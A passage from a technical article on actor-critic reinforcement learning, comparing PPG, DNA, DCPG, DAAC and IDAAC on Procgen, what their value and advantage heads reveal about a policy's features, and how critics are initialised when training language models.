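Then comes the auxiliary phase. The algorithm records the action probabilities π_old that the current policy gives in every stored state, and trains the policy network on the whole buffer with a different loss:

L_joint = E[ ½ (V_A(sₜ) − V̂ₜ)² ] + β E[ KL(π_old(· | sₜ), π(· | sₜ)) ]

V_A is the output of the auxiliary head, a linear layer that shares every earlier layer with the policy head. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved from the recorded ones. It is the sum of π_old ln(π_old / π) over the actions, and it is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The coefficient β, 1 in the standard settings, determines how strongly the loss penalises such changes.

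The critic also trains on the buffer during this phase, again with L_value. The advantage estimates always come from the critic, not from the auxiliary head.

### What the targets contain

The auxiliary head learns to match V̂ₜ, which the algorithm computes in the policy phase and then leaves unchanged. The critic's output V_C doesn't appear in L_joint. For this reason, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) argue in *DNA* that PPG's extra phase is better thought of as an auxiliary task than as distillation.

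The critic does influence the targets, since V̂ₜ is the critic's prediction for the state plus the advantage estimate. But if we write this sum out, the prediction for the state itself cancels:

V̂ₜ = (1 − λ) Σₙ λⁿ⁻¹ [ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV_C(sₜ₊ₙ) ]

Each bracket contains the rewards from the next n steps and the critic's prediction for the state that follows them. With λ = 0.95, the predicted states are 20 steps ahead on average, if the rollout is long enough. Far from the coin in CoinRun, the agent receives no reward for a long time, so the target consists almost entirely of these predictions.

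Lasting errors in the critic therefore reach the policy network, but brief ones mostly don't. If the critic's predictions are too high by the same amount throughout a long level, about 98% of the error reaches the targets. The 2020 CoinRun agent made a brief error when it mistook a background shape for a coin and its prediction jumped by 3 percentage points. If a PPG critic made that mistake for a single frame, the target for that frame would not change, and the target for the frame before would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points. Attributing the critic's output would then show a "coin" that the targets had barely trained the policy's trunk to detect.

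The targets also don't determine which features the auxiliary head will use. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the critic could predict value from the end wall while the policy's trunk learned to predict the same targets from the coin.

### How much value training the policy network gets

In Cobbe and colleagues' settings, four worker processes each run 64 copies of the game for 256 steps per rollout. The rest of the scale follows from that:

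| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per rollout | 4 × 64 × 256 | 65,536 |
| States per auxiliary phase | 32 × 65,536 | 2,097,152 |
| Auxiliary phases in 100 million steps | 100,000,000 / 2,097,152 | about 48 |
| Updates from the policy objective, per cycle | 32 rollouts × 8 | 256 |
| Updates from the joint loss, per cycle | 6 passes × 512 | 3,072 |

A cycle is one policy phase and the auxiliary phase after it. About 92% of the policy network's updates in each cycle come from the joint loss, which trains the network to predict value while keeping its action probabilities roughly the same.

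### Which parts of the design matter

PPG learned faster than a well-tuned PPO agent with a shared trunk in nearly every Procgen game, based on three runs per game. Cobbe and colleagues then varied parts of the design to find out why.

Cobbe and colleagues tried between one and nine passes in the auxiliary phase. More passes generally helped, but there was little further gain after about six. The extra passes could help by improving the policy's features or by making the critic more accurate. When the team moved the critic's extra training into the policy phase, leaving only the joint loss in the auxiliary phase, the agents did almost as well, so it matters little when the critic gets that training.

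Cobbe and colleagues concluded that in Procgen the improvement in the policy's features was the more important benefit. They based this partly on the failure of plain separate networks, which have no joint loss. Such networks later succeeded in Garcin and colleagues' experiments, which weakens that evidence.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32 and found that frequent auxiliary phases hurt performance. They suspected that each phase disturbs the policy. But fewer rollouts also meant less data in each phase. With two rollouts the buffer holds only 131,072 states, while with 32 it holds 2.1 million. The total number of auxiliary updates over training stays the same. The agents may have done worse because each phase had less varied data.

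Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *PPG Reloaded*, found that the variety of the data was important. They tested learning speed and generalisation to new levels on all 16 Procgen games. Agents with frequent auxiliary phases and few passes over the value data matched standard PPG, as long as the data stayed equally varied and the penalty on policy changes equally strong. Long gaps between auxiliary phases are therefore probably not essential in themselves. The team also reduced the computation PPG needs to about that of PPO without losing its high performance.

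PPG also doesn't need two separate networks. Cobbe and colleagues tested a version with a policy head and a value head on one shared trunk. In the policy phase, they stopped the value gradient at the value head so that it couldn't change the shared layers. In the auxiliary phase, they let it change the whole network. This version performed almost as well as standard PPG and took about as long to train as PPO, whereas they report that standard PPG takes roughly twice as long. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the value gradient from changing the policy's layers during the policy phase.

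Anyone interpreting a single-network PPG agent should check its code to see what trained the trunk. The source code of ALF, an open-source reinforcement learning library from Horizon Robotics, includes a note about an important difference in how the paper and OpenAI's released code handle the main value head in this version. According to CleanRL's *Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG)*, which documents another open-source implementation, the original code also contains details missing from the paper that proved important for reproducing the results.

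### What the auxiliary head shows about the policy

A standard PPG agent has two value outputs, V_C from the critic's network and V_A from the policy's. Only V_A depends on the policy's trunk, so only V_A can show that a feature is present there. If an attribution of V_A highlights the end wall, the policy's network contains information about the wall.

This already shows more than a critic with its own trunk can. But training the auxiliary head, unlike fitting a probe, changes the policy's trunk. An accurate V_A shows that the trunk now contains value information, but not that the policy needed it.

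We also can't conclude that the policy uses the information, because the KL penalty allows a feature to enter the trunk while the actions stay the same. Take the invented CoinRun agent that can only go left or right. Suppose its policy logit is 3r, where r is 1 if the path to the right is free, and its trunk doesn't yet detect the end wall. In the auxiliary phase, the trunk learns a feature w that is 1 when the wall is visible, which makes V_A much more accurate. The table compares two possible outcomes for a frame in which the wall is visible:

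| Policy head's weight on w | Probability of right, path free | KL | Probability of right, path blocked | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.017 | 0.731 | 0.120 |

V_A is equally accurate whether the policy head uses the wall or ignores it, but the joint loss is lower if the policy head ignores it. So training in the auxiliary phase favours leaving a feature present but unused. Wang and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty matters for performance, so designers can't just drop it to make the auxiliary head easier to interpret.

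The policy may start using the wall in the next policy phase. Once w is in the trunk, the policy's gradient will tend to change the policy head's weight on it if the wall helps tell good actions from bad ones. Cobbe and colleagues say the auxiliary phase is meant to improve training in later policy phases in this way. PPG's high scores suggest that its policies do come to use some features learned this way, but scores can't show which ones. To find out, someone could remove a feature just after an auxiliary phase and again after the next policy phase, and compare the effects on the action probabilities.

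A KL of zero doesn't even guarantee that the policy still relies on the same features as before. Suppose the policy's logit was 3r + c, where c is 1 when the coin is visible, and changes to 3r + w during the auxiliary phase. The penalty covers only the states in the buffer, which all come from training levels, where the coin and the wall appear together. The action probabilities are therefore identical and the penalty is zero. If we then moved the coin away from the wall, the new policy would behave differently from the old one.

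### Stale predictions and disagreements

The auxiliary head's predictions are also partly out of date. The buffer contains targets from 32 successive policies, so the head learns an average of the values under all of them, as Aitchison and Sweetser point out. Suppose the return from a certain kind of frame rises steadily from 6 to 8 as the agent improves during the policy phase. A head that fits the targets perfectly will predict 7, although the correct value for the current policy is 8.

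Just after the auxiliary phase, the critic has a similar problem, because it has also trained on the old targets for six passes. The two outputs then diverge during the next policy phase, because the critic receives 256 updates on new data while the auxiliary head receives none, and the policy's gradient changes the features that the head depends on.

This can affect a finished agent too. A run of 100 million steps contains about 1,526 rollouts, and the last full cycle ends after rollout 1,504. If training stops there, at the end of the run, the auxiliary head is about 22 rollouts out of date. The best time to read it is right after an auxiliary phase.

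Suppose that for many similar frames the critic predicts about 9 and the auxiliary head about 6. There are several possible explanations. The policy's trunk may lack a feature that the critic uses, the auxiliary head may be out of date, or the critic may be wrong. To distinguish between them, a researcher could freeze the policy network, play new episodes with the current policy and fit a new linear head to the returns:

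- **The returns average 6:** the critic was wrong about these frames.
- **The returns average 9 and the new head predicts 9:** the policy's trunk contained the necessary information, and the old head was out of date or poorly fitted.
- **The returns average 9 and the new head still predicts 6:** the policy's trunk probably lacks the information, or holds it in a form that a linear head can't extract.

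The last result would be the most useful for studying the policy. The policy head can't use a feature that is missing from the policy's trunk, so comparing two value outputs could rule out an explanation of the agent's behaviour that relies on that feature.

Agreement between the outputs is much weaker evidence. Both networks learned from the same targets, so we expect them to agree on ordinary levels even if they rely on different features. Levels with the coin moved away from the wall would be a better test, because a critic that relied on the wall would give different predictions from an auxiliary head that relied on the coin.

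### Value information and level information

Garcin and colleagues also applied their information measurements to PPG agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. The table gives the share of the information available in the frames that reached each trunk:

| Agent | Actor, value | Actor, level | Critic, value | Critic, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared trunk | 89.3% | 65.2% | same trunk | same trunk |
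| PPO, separate networks | 90.1% | 52.3% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| PPG, single network | 85.9% | 70.0% | same trunk | same trunk |
| PPG, separate networks | 94.1% | 75.5% | 99.2% | 81.6% |

PPG trains its actor's trunk to predict value, and the clearest measured effect is that the trunk holds more information about which level the agent is playing. The share of level information is 23 points higher in the PPG actor than in the separate PPO actor, which is more than six times the standard error of the difference. The share of value information is only 4 points higher, which is less than the standard error, though the cap on these estimates could hide a real increase.

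This makes sense if part of the value depends on the level, as in the Ninja example, because an auxiliary head can learn to recognise levels just as a critic can. Garcin and colleagues proved that when a trunk gains level-specific information about value and nothing else changes, its total information about the level also rises. They therefore question whether value distillation always improves the policy's features.

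Garcin and colleagues point out an apparent contradiction in their results. PPO scored higher with separate networks, which remove all value training from the actor's trunk. But PPG also did much better than shared PPO, even though its actor's trunk received four times as many value updates.

Garcin and colleagues repeated an experiment by Wang and colleagues that changed how much data each auxiliary phase used, and tracked the information in the actor's trunk. Information about the level rose mainly because of the additional updates. Scores and information about value rose only when the auxiliary phase used large, varied batches. Garcin and colleagues concluded that varied data leads the trunk to learn value features that carry over between levels, and that these features raise scores.

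Garcin and colleagues ran 64 copies of a game for 256 steps per rollout. If an episode lasts 256 steps, one rollout contains parts of at most 128 episodes, too few to cover all 200 training levels, while a full cycle of 32 rollouts contains about 2,000 episodes, or about ten per level. A head trained on one rollout could predict many of the targets by memorising episodes. That works less well when the same level comes up ten times with different outcomes, so features such as the distance to the goal become more useful. Recognising the level still helps, though, which may be why the PPG actor held so much level information despite its varied data.

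Garcin and colleagues did not separately measure the value information that carries over between levels, so their explanation is an inference from scores and totals. The original PPG experiments provide some independent support. Cobbe and colleagues trained and tested their agents on the full range of levels, where the same level rarely came up twice, so recognising a level from earlier in training was almost useless. PPG still learned faster than PPO in nearly every game.

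The critic is probably a better guide to the policy in PPG than in separate PPO. In separate PPO, the critic's share of level information was 36 points higher than the actor's. In PPG the gap is only 6 points, so if a probe finds a lot of level information in the critic, the policy's trunk probably contains a lot too. However, the totals don't show that it is the same information. The critic might recognise a level by its background and the policy's trunk by the layout of its platforms.

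The figures also suggest that the policy head may ignore much of this information. An actor whose actions depended heavily on recognising training levels should do badly on new ones, but PPG agents hold more level information than PPO agents and generalise better. This would fit the way the KL penalty works, but confirming it would require removing the information and measuring how the action probabilities change.

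### DNA and DCPG

Two later algorithms changed what the policy's trunk learns from and when. Aitchison and Sweetser's Dual Network Architecture (DNA) trains the auxiliary head on the critic's own output instead of the stored targets:

L_DNA = E[ (V_A(sₜ) − V_C(sₜ))² ] + β E[ KL(π_old(· | sₜ), π(· | sₜ)) ]

The gradient changes only the policy network. DNA has no large buffer. After each rollout, it updates the policy and then the critic, and applies this loss to the states just collected.

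The reason for this design is that the policy's gradient is much noisier than the critic's. On three Atari games, Aitchison and Sweetser estimated the size of the random part of each gradient relative to the true gradient. By the end of training, this ratio was 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the critic. Value is therefore much easier to learn from limited data, and features learned for it could help the policy. The critic's output is an even less noisy target than the returns because it doesn't depend on what happened later in a single episode.

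DNA did worse without this distillation step. On a separate set of five Atari games, the full algorithm outperformed both PPO and PPG by a wide margin. It used only 16,384 states per distillation step, which seems to conflict with the finding that PPG needs large, varied batches. Small batches may do less harm in Atari than in Procgen because an Atari game doesn't have hundreds of separate levels for the network to memorise.

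DNA comes closer than PPG to copying the critic. If the critic responds to a background shape in one frame as if it were a coin, the policy's trunk has to reproduce the resulting jump in value. A disagreement between the auxiliary head and the critic just after distillation is also easier to interpret, because the head was trained to match the critic's current output. But DNA copies only that output. The two networks have nearly the same structure, so the policy's trunk could compute the critic's function in the same way, but the loss doesn't require it to use the same features.

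Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, went back to a single trunk. Their algorithm, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), has one policy head and one value head, with no auxiliary head. In the policy phase, it trains the policy and penalises any change in the value output:

C_V = E[ ½ (V(sₜ) − V_old(sₜ))² ]

In the auxiliary phase, it trains the value output on a large buffer and penalises changes in the action probabilities, as PPG does.

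The delay is meant to stop the critic from memorising recent data. Moon and colleagues compared the directions of the critic's gradients for pairs of states to measure how much an update that improves its prediction for one state also improves its prediction for the other. In PPG, the gradients became less aligned as the number of training levels grew, which suggests that the critic was learning each state separately. They were more aligned in DCPG than in PPG in 12 of the 16 Procgen games. DCPG's critic may therefore depend more on features that apply to many states, although alignment doesn't show which features those are.

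DCPG always computes its value output from the trunk that the policy uses, so any feature the value output relies on is also in the policy's network. But the algorithm holds this output nearly constant while the policy improves. In DCPG agents trained on 200 levels, Moon and colleagues found that predicted values for opening frames were too low early in training and caught up with the true values later. A low value in a partly trained DCPG agent may therefore reflect the performance of an earlier version of the policy rather than the current one.

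## What do DAAC and IDAAC leave in the policy network instead of value?

PPG, DNA and DCPG all train the policy's trunk to predict value. In Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), Raileanu and Fergus trained it to predict the advantage instead. They wanted to give the trunk a steady training signal without teaching it to recognise levels. Their extension, Invariant DAAC (IDAAC), also discourages the trunk from encoding how much of an episode is left.

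### The advantage head

DAAC's critic is a separate network that shares no weights with the policy's. The policy network has the usual policy head and an advantage head, which combines the trunk's features with an action and outputs a predicted advantage, A_θ(s, a). Training maximises

J_DAAC = L + αₛ E[ S(π(· | sₜ)) ] − αₐ E[ (A_θ(sₜ, aₜ) − Âₜ)² ]

Here L is PPO's clipped objective, S is the policy's entropy, and the last term is the advantage head's squared error. On Procgen, Raileanu and Fergus set αₛ to 0.01 and chose 0.25 for αₐ after trying six settings. The policy network trains on all three terms at once, so DAAC needs no auxiliary phase. The value error never changes the policy's trunk.

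The estimate Âₜ appears both in L, where it determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of an action, and in the last term, where it is the target for the advantage head. The advantage error keeps training the trunk even when the policy objective has almost stopped doing so. For example, imagine an agent that can only go left or right and goes right with a probability of 0.953, with both heads having a weight of 1 on some feature. If it goes right, the estimate is +1 and the advantage head predicted 0, the policy objective pushes the feature up by 0.047 and the advantage error pushes it up by 0.5. The first push shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes certain, but the second doesn't. The advantage error is no less noisy, though, because it uses the same estimates.

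### Why advantages depend less on the level

In the Ninja example, the agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Suppose it always moves right from the opening frame, and we ask what two other choices would cost:

| | 24-step level | 50-step level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the opening frame | 9.763 | 9.512 | 0.251 |
| Advantage of moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of an action that wastes two steps | −0.0195 | −0.0190 | 0.0005 |
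| Advantage of a fatal action | −9.763 | −9.512 | 0.251 |

Wasting two steps multiplies the return by 0.999², which lowers the value by about 0.2% in either level. A value head that can't tell the levels apart is off by about 0.13 each time. An advantage head with the same limitation can predict −0.0193 for the wasteful action and be off by only 0.00025. The advantage head therefore has to distinguish the actions to predict accurately, but distinguishing the levels would barely reduce its error.

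Fatal actions are an exception because they lose the whole value, so their advantage varies between levels as much as the value does. The advantage head can still get most of the prediction right by learning which actions are fatal, and a trained agent seldom takes them, so the head still has a weak incentive to recognise levels.

It also helps DAAC if the critic has memorised the training levels, because this keeps differences between levels out of the advantage estimates that the policy network learns from. If the critic predicted the same value for both opening frames, it would have to correct its prediction by about 0.13, up or down, once the levels began to look different. That correction would enter the advantage estimates for the steps just before, and it would be more than six times as large as the value lost by wasting two steps.

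Raileanu and Fergus plotted DAAC's outputs over single episodes of CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper. The critic's value rose almost linearly during the episode, while the predicted advantage showed no clear trend. This is weak evidence about what the trunk encodes, because advantages average to zero by definition in every state when actions are drawn from the policy. A correct advantage head would therefore show no such trend even if the trunk encoded the number of steps taken. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage improves generalisation.

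### Hiding the order of frames

IDAAC adds a discriminator, a network that receives the trunk's features for two frames of the same episode and outputs D, the probability that the first one it was given came earlier. Training adjusts the discriminator to get the order right, and adjusts the trunk to leave it guessing. The trunk's part of this contest is the loss

L_E = −½ ln D − ½ ln(1 − D)

which is lowest, at 0.69, when D is ½. If the discriminator is 90% sure, the loss is 1.20. The policy network's full objective is then

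J_IDAAC = J_DAAC − αᵢ L_E

The critic has no such loss and can track progress freely.

When the goal is out of sight, features that encode the number of steps remaining depend on recognising the level. These features would also reveal which of two frames came first, so training the trunk to hide this order should discourage it from learning them.

But a feature can reveal the order without being specific to one level, and the other way round. Take an invented 24-step episode in which the end wall is visible in the last six frames. The table shows how often a discriminator could order two random frames correctly if it had only one feature:

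| Feature | Correct order | Same meaning in new levels? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps left, memorised for this level | 100% | no |
| End wall visible | 70% | yes |
| Background colour, constant throughout the level | 50% | no |

The loss would discourage the wall feature, which carries over to new levels, but not a background colour that identifies the level. Raileanu and Fergus point out that Procgen backgrounds can change across a level, and the loss discourages any background features that reveal progress. They acknowledge that invariance to the number of remaining steps won't help with every problem.

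The loss may change the trunk only slightly, because its weight αᵢ is small. The best value on Procgen was 0.001, the smallest of the six that Raileanu and Fergus tried. At that weight, reducing the discriminator from 90% confidence to guessing improves the objective by about 0.0005, as much as reducing the advantage head's mean squared error by 0.002. A feature that reveals the order can therefore remain in the trunk if it helps either head even slightly.

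### Scores on new levels

Raileanu and Fergus trained each agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels of every Procgen game, with ten runs per game. The scores below are relative to shared-trunk PPO, which counts as 100 in each column:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* states that DAAC and IDAAC outperformed every other method on both training and new levels, but in its own results PPG was clearly ahead on the training levels. The difference between IDAAC and DAAC is much smaller than the standard deviation, which is about 6 points for each.

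DAAC's lead over PPG on new levels comes from two games, BigFish and Plunder. Over the other 14 games, both agents' relative scores average about 130. BigFish has a large effect on the overall average partly because PPO scored only 3.7 there, so DAAC's 17.8 counts as 481.

The raw scores for individual games give a mixed picture of the argument about memorised levels:

| Game | PPG, training | PPG, new | DAAC, training | DAAC, new |
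|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 19.9 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Climber | 10.2 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Ninja | 8.9 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Plunder | 16.4 | 14.3 | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| StarPilot | 49.6 | 47.2 | 38.0 | 36.4 |

BigFish and Climber fit the argument best, because the two agents did equally well on the training levels but DAAC kept much more of its score on new ones. In Ninja, the game that Raileanu and Fergus used to explain the problem, replacing value with advantage made almost no difference. In Plunder and StarPilot, one agent was better on both the training and the new levels, which suggests a difference in learning speed more than in memorisation.

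DAAC's training scores were sometimes lower than PPO's. In Maze, DAAC scored 6.6 on the training levels and PPO scored 9.1, but both scored 5.5 on new levels. DAAC apparently memorised less in Maze without learning anything that generalised better.

Raileanu and Fergus also tested the agents on three simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, using different videos for training and testing. DAAC and IDAAC clearly outperformed PPO and PPG. Their advantage is therefore not limited to Procgen, though ignoring the background helps an agent in these tasks too.

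### Which part of the design helped?

DAAC differs from shared-trunk PPO in having a separate critic, extra training passes for that critic, and an advantage head on the policy network. To find out which of these differences mattered, Raileanu and Fergus trained two variants, with five runs per game. DVAC replaces the advantage head with a value head, and AAC adds an advantage head to ordinary shared-trunk PPO. Garcin and colleagues later trained a variant missing from this comparison, with separate networks and no extra head.

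| Agent | Networks | What trains the policy's trunk besides the policy objective |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared trunk | one | value |
| AAC | one | value and advantage |
| DVAC | two | value |
| DAAC | two | advantage |
| PPO, separate networks | two | nothing |

DAAC did better than DVAC and AAC in most games, on both training levels and new ones, and about as well in CaveFlyer and Maze. AAC's lower scores show that adding an advantage head to a shared trunk isn't enough to match DAAC. DVAC keeps DAAC's separate critic but trains the policy's trunk on value, so its lower scores show that advantage was the better training target, at least when the trunk learns from one rollout at a time. PPG also trains on value, but with much more varied data.

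These comparisons don't show that the advantage head itself is useful. DAAC could have beaten DVAC just because its policy network wasn't trained on the value loss. Raileanu and Fergus didn't train separate networks without an extra head. Garcin and colleagues did, and found that adding an advantage head with DAAC's weight of 0.25 had no noticeable effect on scores.

The two sets of experiments suggest that most of DAAC's benefit comes from keeping value training out of the policy's trunk and giving the critic more training passes. The advantage head may help in other designs, such as the partly shared networks that Nafi and colleagues tested.

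### What remains in the trunk

The lack of a value loss doesn't mean that the trunk lacks information about value. Garcin and colleagues measured the share of the information available in the frames that reached the actor's trunk:

| Agent | Value, no advantage head | Value, with advantage head | Level, no advantage head | Level, with advantage head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate networks | 90.1% | 96.9% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
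| PPG, separate networks | 94.1% | 98.4% | 75.5% | 63.3% |

A PPO actor with an advantage head, which is essentially DAAC, held nearly all the value information in its frames. The increase from 90.1% to 96.9% is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the advantage head displaced value information. This isn't surprising, since some features, such as one that detects buzzsaws, help to predict both value and advantage.

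The advantage head also left the PPO actor's level information unchanged. In PPG, it lowered the share by 12 points, more than four times the standard error. This is good evidence that predicting the advantage can reduce the level information in a trunk, but only in an agent whose value training had already put a lot of it there.

Raileanu and Fergus looked for level-specific features by changing the background, which shouldn't affect the best action. For each of Ninja, Jumper and Climber, they took 1,000 frames from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each frame with other backgrounds, and measured how much each network's activations and outputs changed. The features in the DAAC and IDAAC trunks changed less than those of PPO and PPG agents trained on the same number of levels. The predicted advantages also changed less overall than the other agents' predicted values. However, values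 are around 10 in these games and most advantages are close to zero, so we would expect advantages to change less anyway.

The action probabilities are the best guide to what the policy uses, and Raileanu and Fergus found no significant difference in them between the agents. They consider this result inconclusive because some actions are interchangeable. In Ninja, for example, two actions move the character right, and shifting probability from one to the other changes nothing in the game. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before comparing the agents would remove this problem. The experiment suggests that DAAC's trunk is less sensitive to the background, but leaves open whether its policy is too.

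### Reading the critic and the advantage head

DAAC's critic tracks the time left in a level, and its trunk is separate from the policy's. The critic therefore reveals no more about the policy than it would in any other agent with separate networks. It can also be unclear which reward the critic predicts. In *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) added exploration bonuses to DAAC and gave its critic two outputs. One predicts the task reward alone, and the other the task reward plus the bonuses. They trained the agent on the combined reward, so the second output can be high for a state because it is unfamiliar, even if it is useless for the task.

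The advantage head is more promising because, like PPG's auxiliary head, it uses the policy's trunk, so any feature it relies on is present there. Its task is also closer to the policy head's than a value head's task is, because the advantage and policy heads both have to distinguish between actions and learn from the same estimates. They still have separate weights, so the advantage head may rely on features that the policy head does not use.

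The advantage head can't show which states the agent favours. Suppose the coin is one step away in one frame and 200 steps away in another, and the policy makes the best move in both. The values are about 10 and 8.2, but the advantage of the best move is zero in each. Whatever makes a whole situation good or bad changes the return of every action equally, so it cancels out of the advantage.

The head does allow a comparison between states that the agent could reach from the same place. In a game without randomness, if neither of two actions earns an immediate reward, their advantages differ by

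A(s, a₁) − A(s, a₂) = γ [ V(s₁) − V(s₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the states they lead to. At a fork, the head's output therefore indicates which branch promises more reward under the current policy. Comparing states that are far apart would require adding up predictions along a route. An error of 0.01 at each of 24 steps could add up to 0.24, almost the whole difference in value between the two Ninja levels.

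The advantage head could be particularly useful where it favours a different action from the policy. Suppose we place the coin one step to the character's left. If the advantage head scores "left" highest but the policy still goes right, the trunk probably contains a feature for the coin's position that the policy head hardly uses. If both favour "right", we can't tell whether the trunk lacks the feature or the advantage head hasn't learned to use it, because the coin was always on the right in training.

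The advantage head's predictions for actions that the policy rarely takes need particular caution, because the head learns only from actions the agent took. If the policy goes right 99.9% of the time, only one step in a thousand trains the head on any other action, and its predictions for those actions may date from an earlier stage of training.

Even so, DAAC's advantage head has a clearer meaning than some other advantage outputs. *Dueling* critics, which *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) tested, add a value output and an advantage output to get an action's expected return. In the version that worked best, training constrained only the sum. Adding 1 to the value and subtracting 1 from every advantage would leave that sum unchanged, so neither output means much by itself. DAAC avoids this problem by training its head directly on advantage estimates.

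The meaning of the advantage head's output also depends on how those estimates are scaled. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers*, from September 2026, uses DAAC to train a policy that chooses which of four numerical optimisation algorithms should work on a problem next, and for how many iterations. Before training the advantage head, the paper's method subtracts the batch's average from the estimates and divides the result by their standard deviation. An output of +1 therefore means one standard deviation above the batch's average, not one extra unit of reward. The trained policy outperformed each of the four algorithms on unseen problems at all but the smallest budgets. However, comparing it with single algorithms and random schedules doesn't show how much DAAC contributed.

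### Probing an IDAAC trunk

If a probe fails to predict value from an IDAAC policy's trunk, that is poor evidence that the policy has no goal, such as reaching the coin, and only reacts to nearby obstacles. Within an episode, value rises as the coin gets closer, so the features most useful to the probe are also among the most useful to the discriminator, and IDAAC's extra loss is designed to discourage those features.

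A policy can pursue the coin without those features, because it needs the direction to move in, not the distance to the coin. In a maze, a feature for the direction of the next turn could guide the agent all the way to the goal even if it contains almost no information about value.

The probe could also miss information that the policy uses. The trunk is trained against only one discriminator, which learns alongside it, so the trunk may encode progress in a form that this discriminator can't detect. A linear probe might miss it too, while the policy head could still use it in combination with other features.

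A successful probe would also need careful interpretation, because the trunk might still contain nothing about the distance to the coin. The discriminator always compares frames from the same episode, so the loss does not penalise a feature that stays constant throughout a level. A probe could use such a feature to recognise the training levels in which the agent usually does well, and so predict value quite accurately on those levels.

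To find out first how much the extra loss removed, a researcher could freeze the trunks of a DAAC and an IDAAC agent and train a new discriminator on each. If both discriminators ordered frames equally well, the extra loss would be an unlikely reason for a value probe's failure. This result is possible because the loss had a tiny weight on Procgen. If the discriminator did much worse on IDAAC, a failed value probe would mostly reflect the training method, and the researcher would have to look for the policy's goal in its behaviour.

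## Does the choice matter for language models trained with a critic?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is an agent whose policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words it writes one at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the response, for example 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward and no discounting, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. Many current methods train without a critic, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes them as the default.

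As in games, developers who keep a critic can attach a value head to the policy's transformer or train a second network. The second network usually starts as a copy of an existing model rather than from random weights, and the choice of model affects what the critic and the policy have in common.

### A value head on the policy's own transformer

OpenAI's 2019 code for training language models on human preferences gave the policy a value head, as Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared shared and separate networks on summarisation, and the separate networks clearly earned more reward. The concern with sharing was that early updates from the value loss would partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. Procgen agents don't face this risk because they start from random weights. But separation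 also let the critic start from a trained reward model, which may explain part of the gain.

A newer comparison, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), found no such gap. It used PPO to train OpenVLA, a transformer that takes in images and instructions and outputs robot actions as tokens. The policy earned about as much reward when the critic had its own transformer as when the critic was a value head on the policy's transformer, but training with the separate critic was 35% slower and used 83% more memory. Robot control is a different task from writing, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result.

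Current language-model work still uses shared designs. *CLaaS* (2026) includes a PPO agent with a value head on the transformer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. *ADAPT* stops the value loss from changing the shared layers, so its value head is in effect a probe trained alongside the policy.

### A critic that starts as a reward model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), with a critic separate from the policy. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, a network that scores responses. To make the reward model, OpenAI replaced the output layer of a 6-billion-parameter language model with one that produces a single number, then trained the model on people's rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter critic for all its policies, which had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters.

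*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this way of initializing the critic as the established standard. *Tulu 3* (2024) used it even for tasks where the reward came from automatically checking the answer. The critic therefore started with features for general human preferences, although it was being trained to predict correctness.

A critic like this starts with features learned from rankings, whereas InstructGPT's policies learned directly only from demonstrations and were affected by the rankings only through the reward and the advantage estimates. Labellers ranking the training data prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, so features that distinguish helpful responses from merely accurate ones would have helped the reward model predict the rankings.

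Tests of the reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* show what a critic can inherit. In 97.4% of comparisons, the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred a summary to a version with the people's roles reversed. But in about 42% of comparisons, it preferred a post's title written twice to the same title written once. A critic copied from this model starts with whatever features produce both results. Attribution might then show that repetition raises the critic's value estimate, even if the policy never repeats itself.

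Some inherited features come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared the words that reward models score highest and lowest, and found that the human values these models favour differ systematically depending on their base model. A policy with the same base model may share these biases, but if its base model is different, the critic may have biases that the policy never had.

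A critic initialized from the reward model can also start with poor predictions. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. Soon after PPO training began, the solutions became much shorter and accuracy fell. The researchers traced both changes to the critic. A reward model learns to score a response only at its final token, and it tends to give lower scores at earlier tokens, where the response is incomplete.

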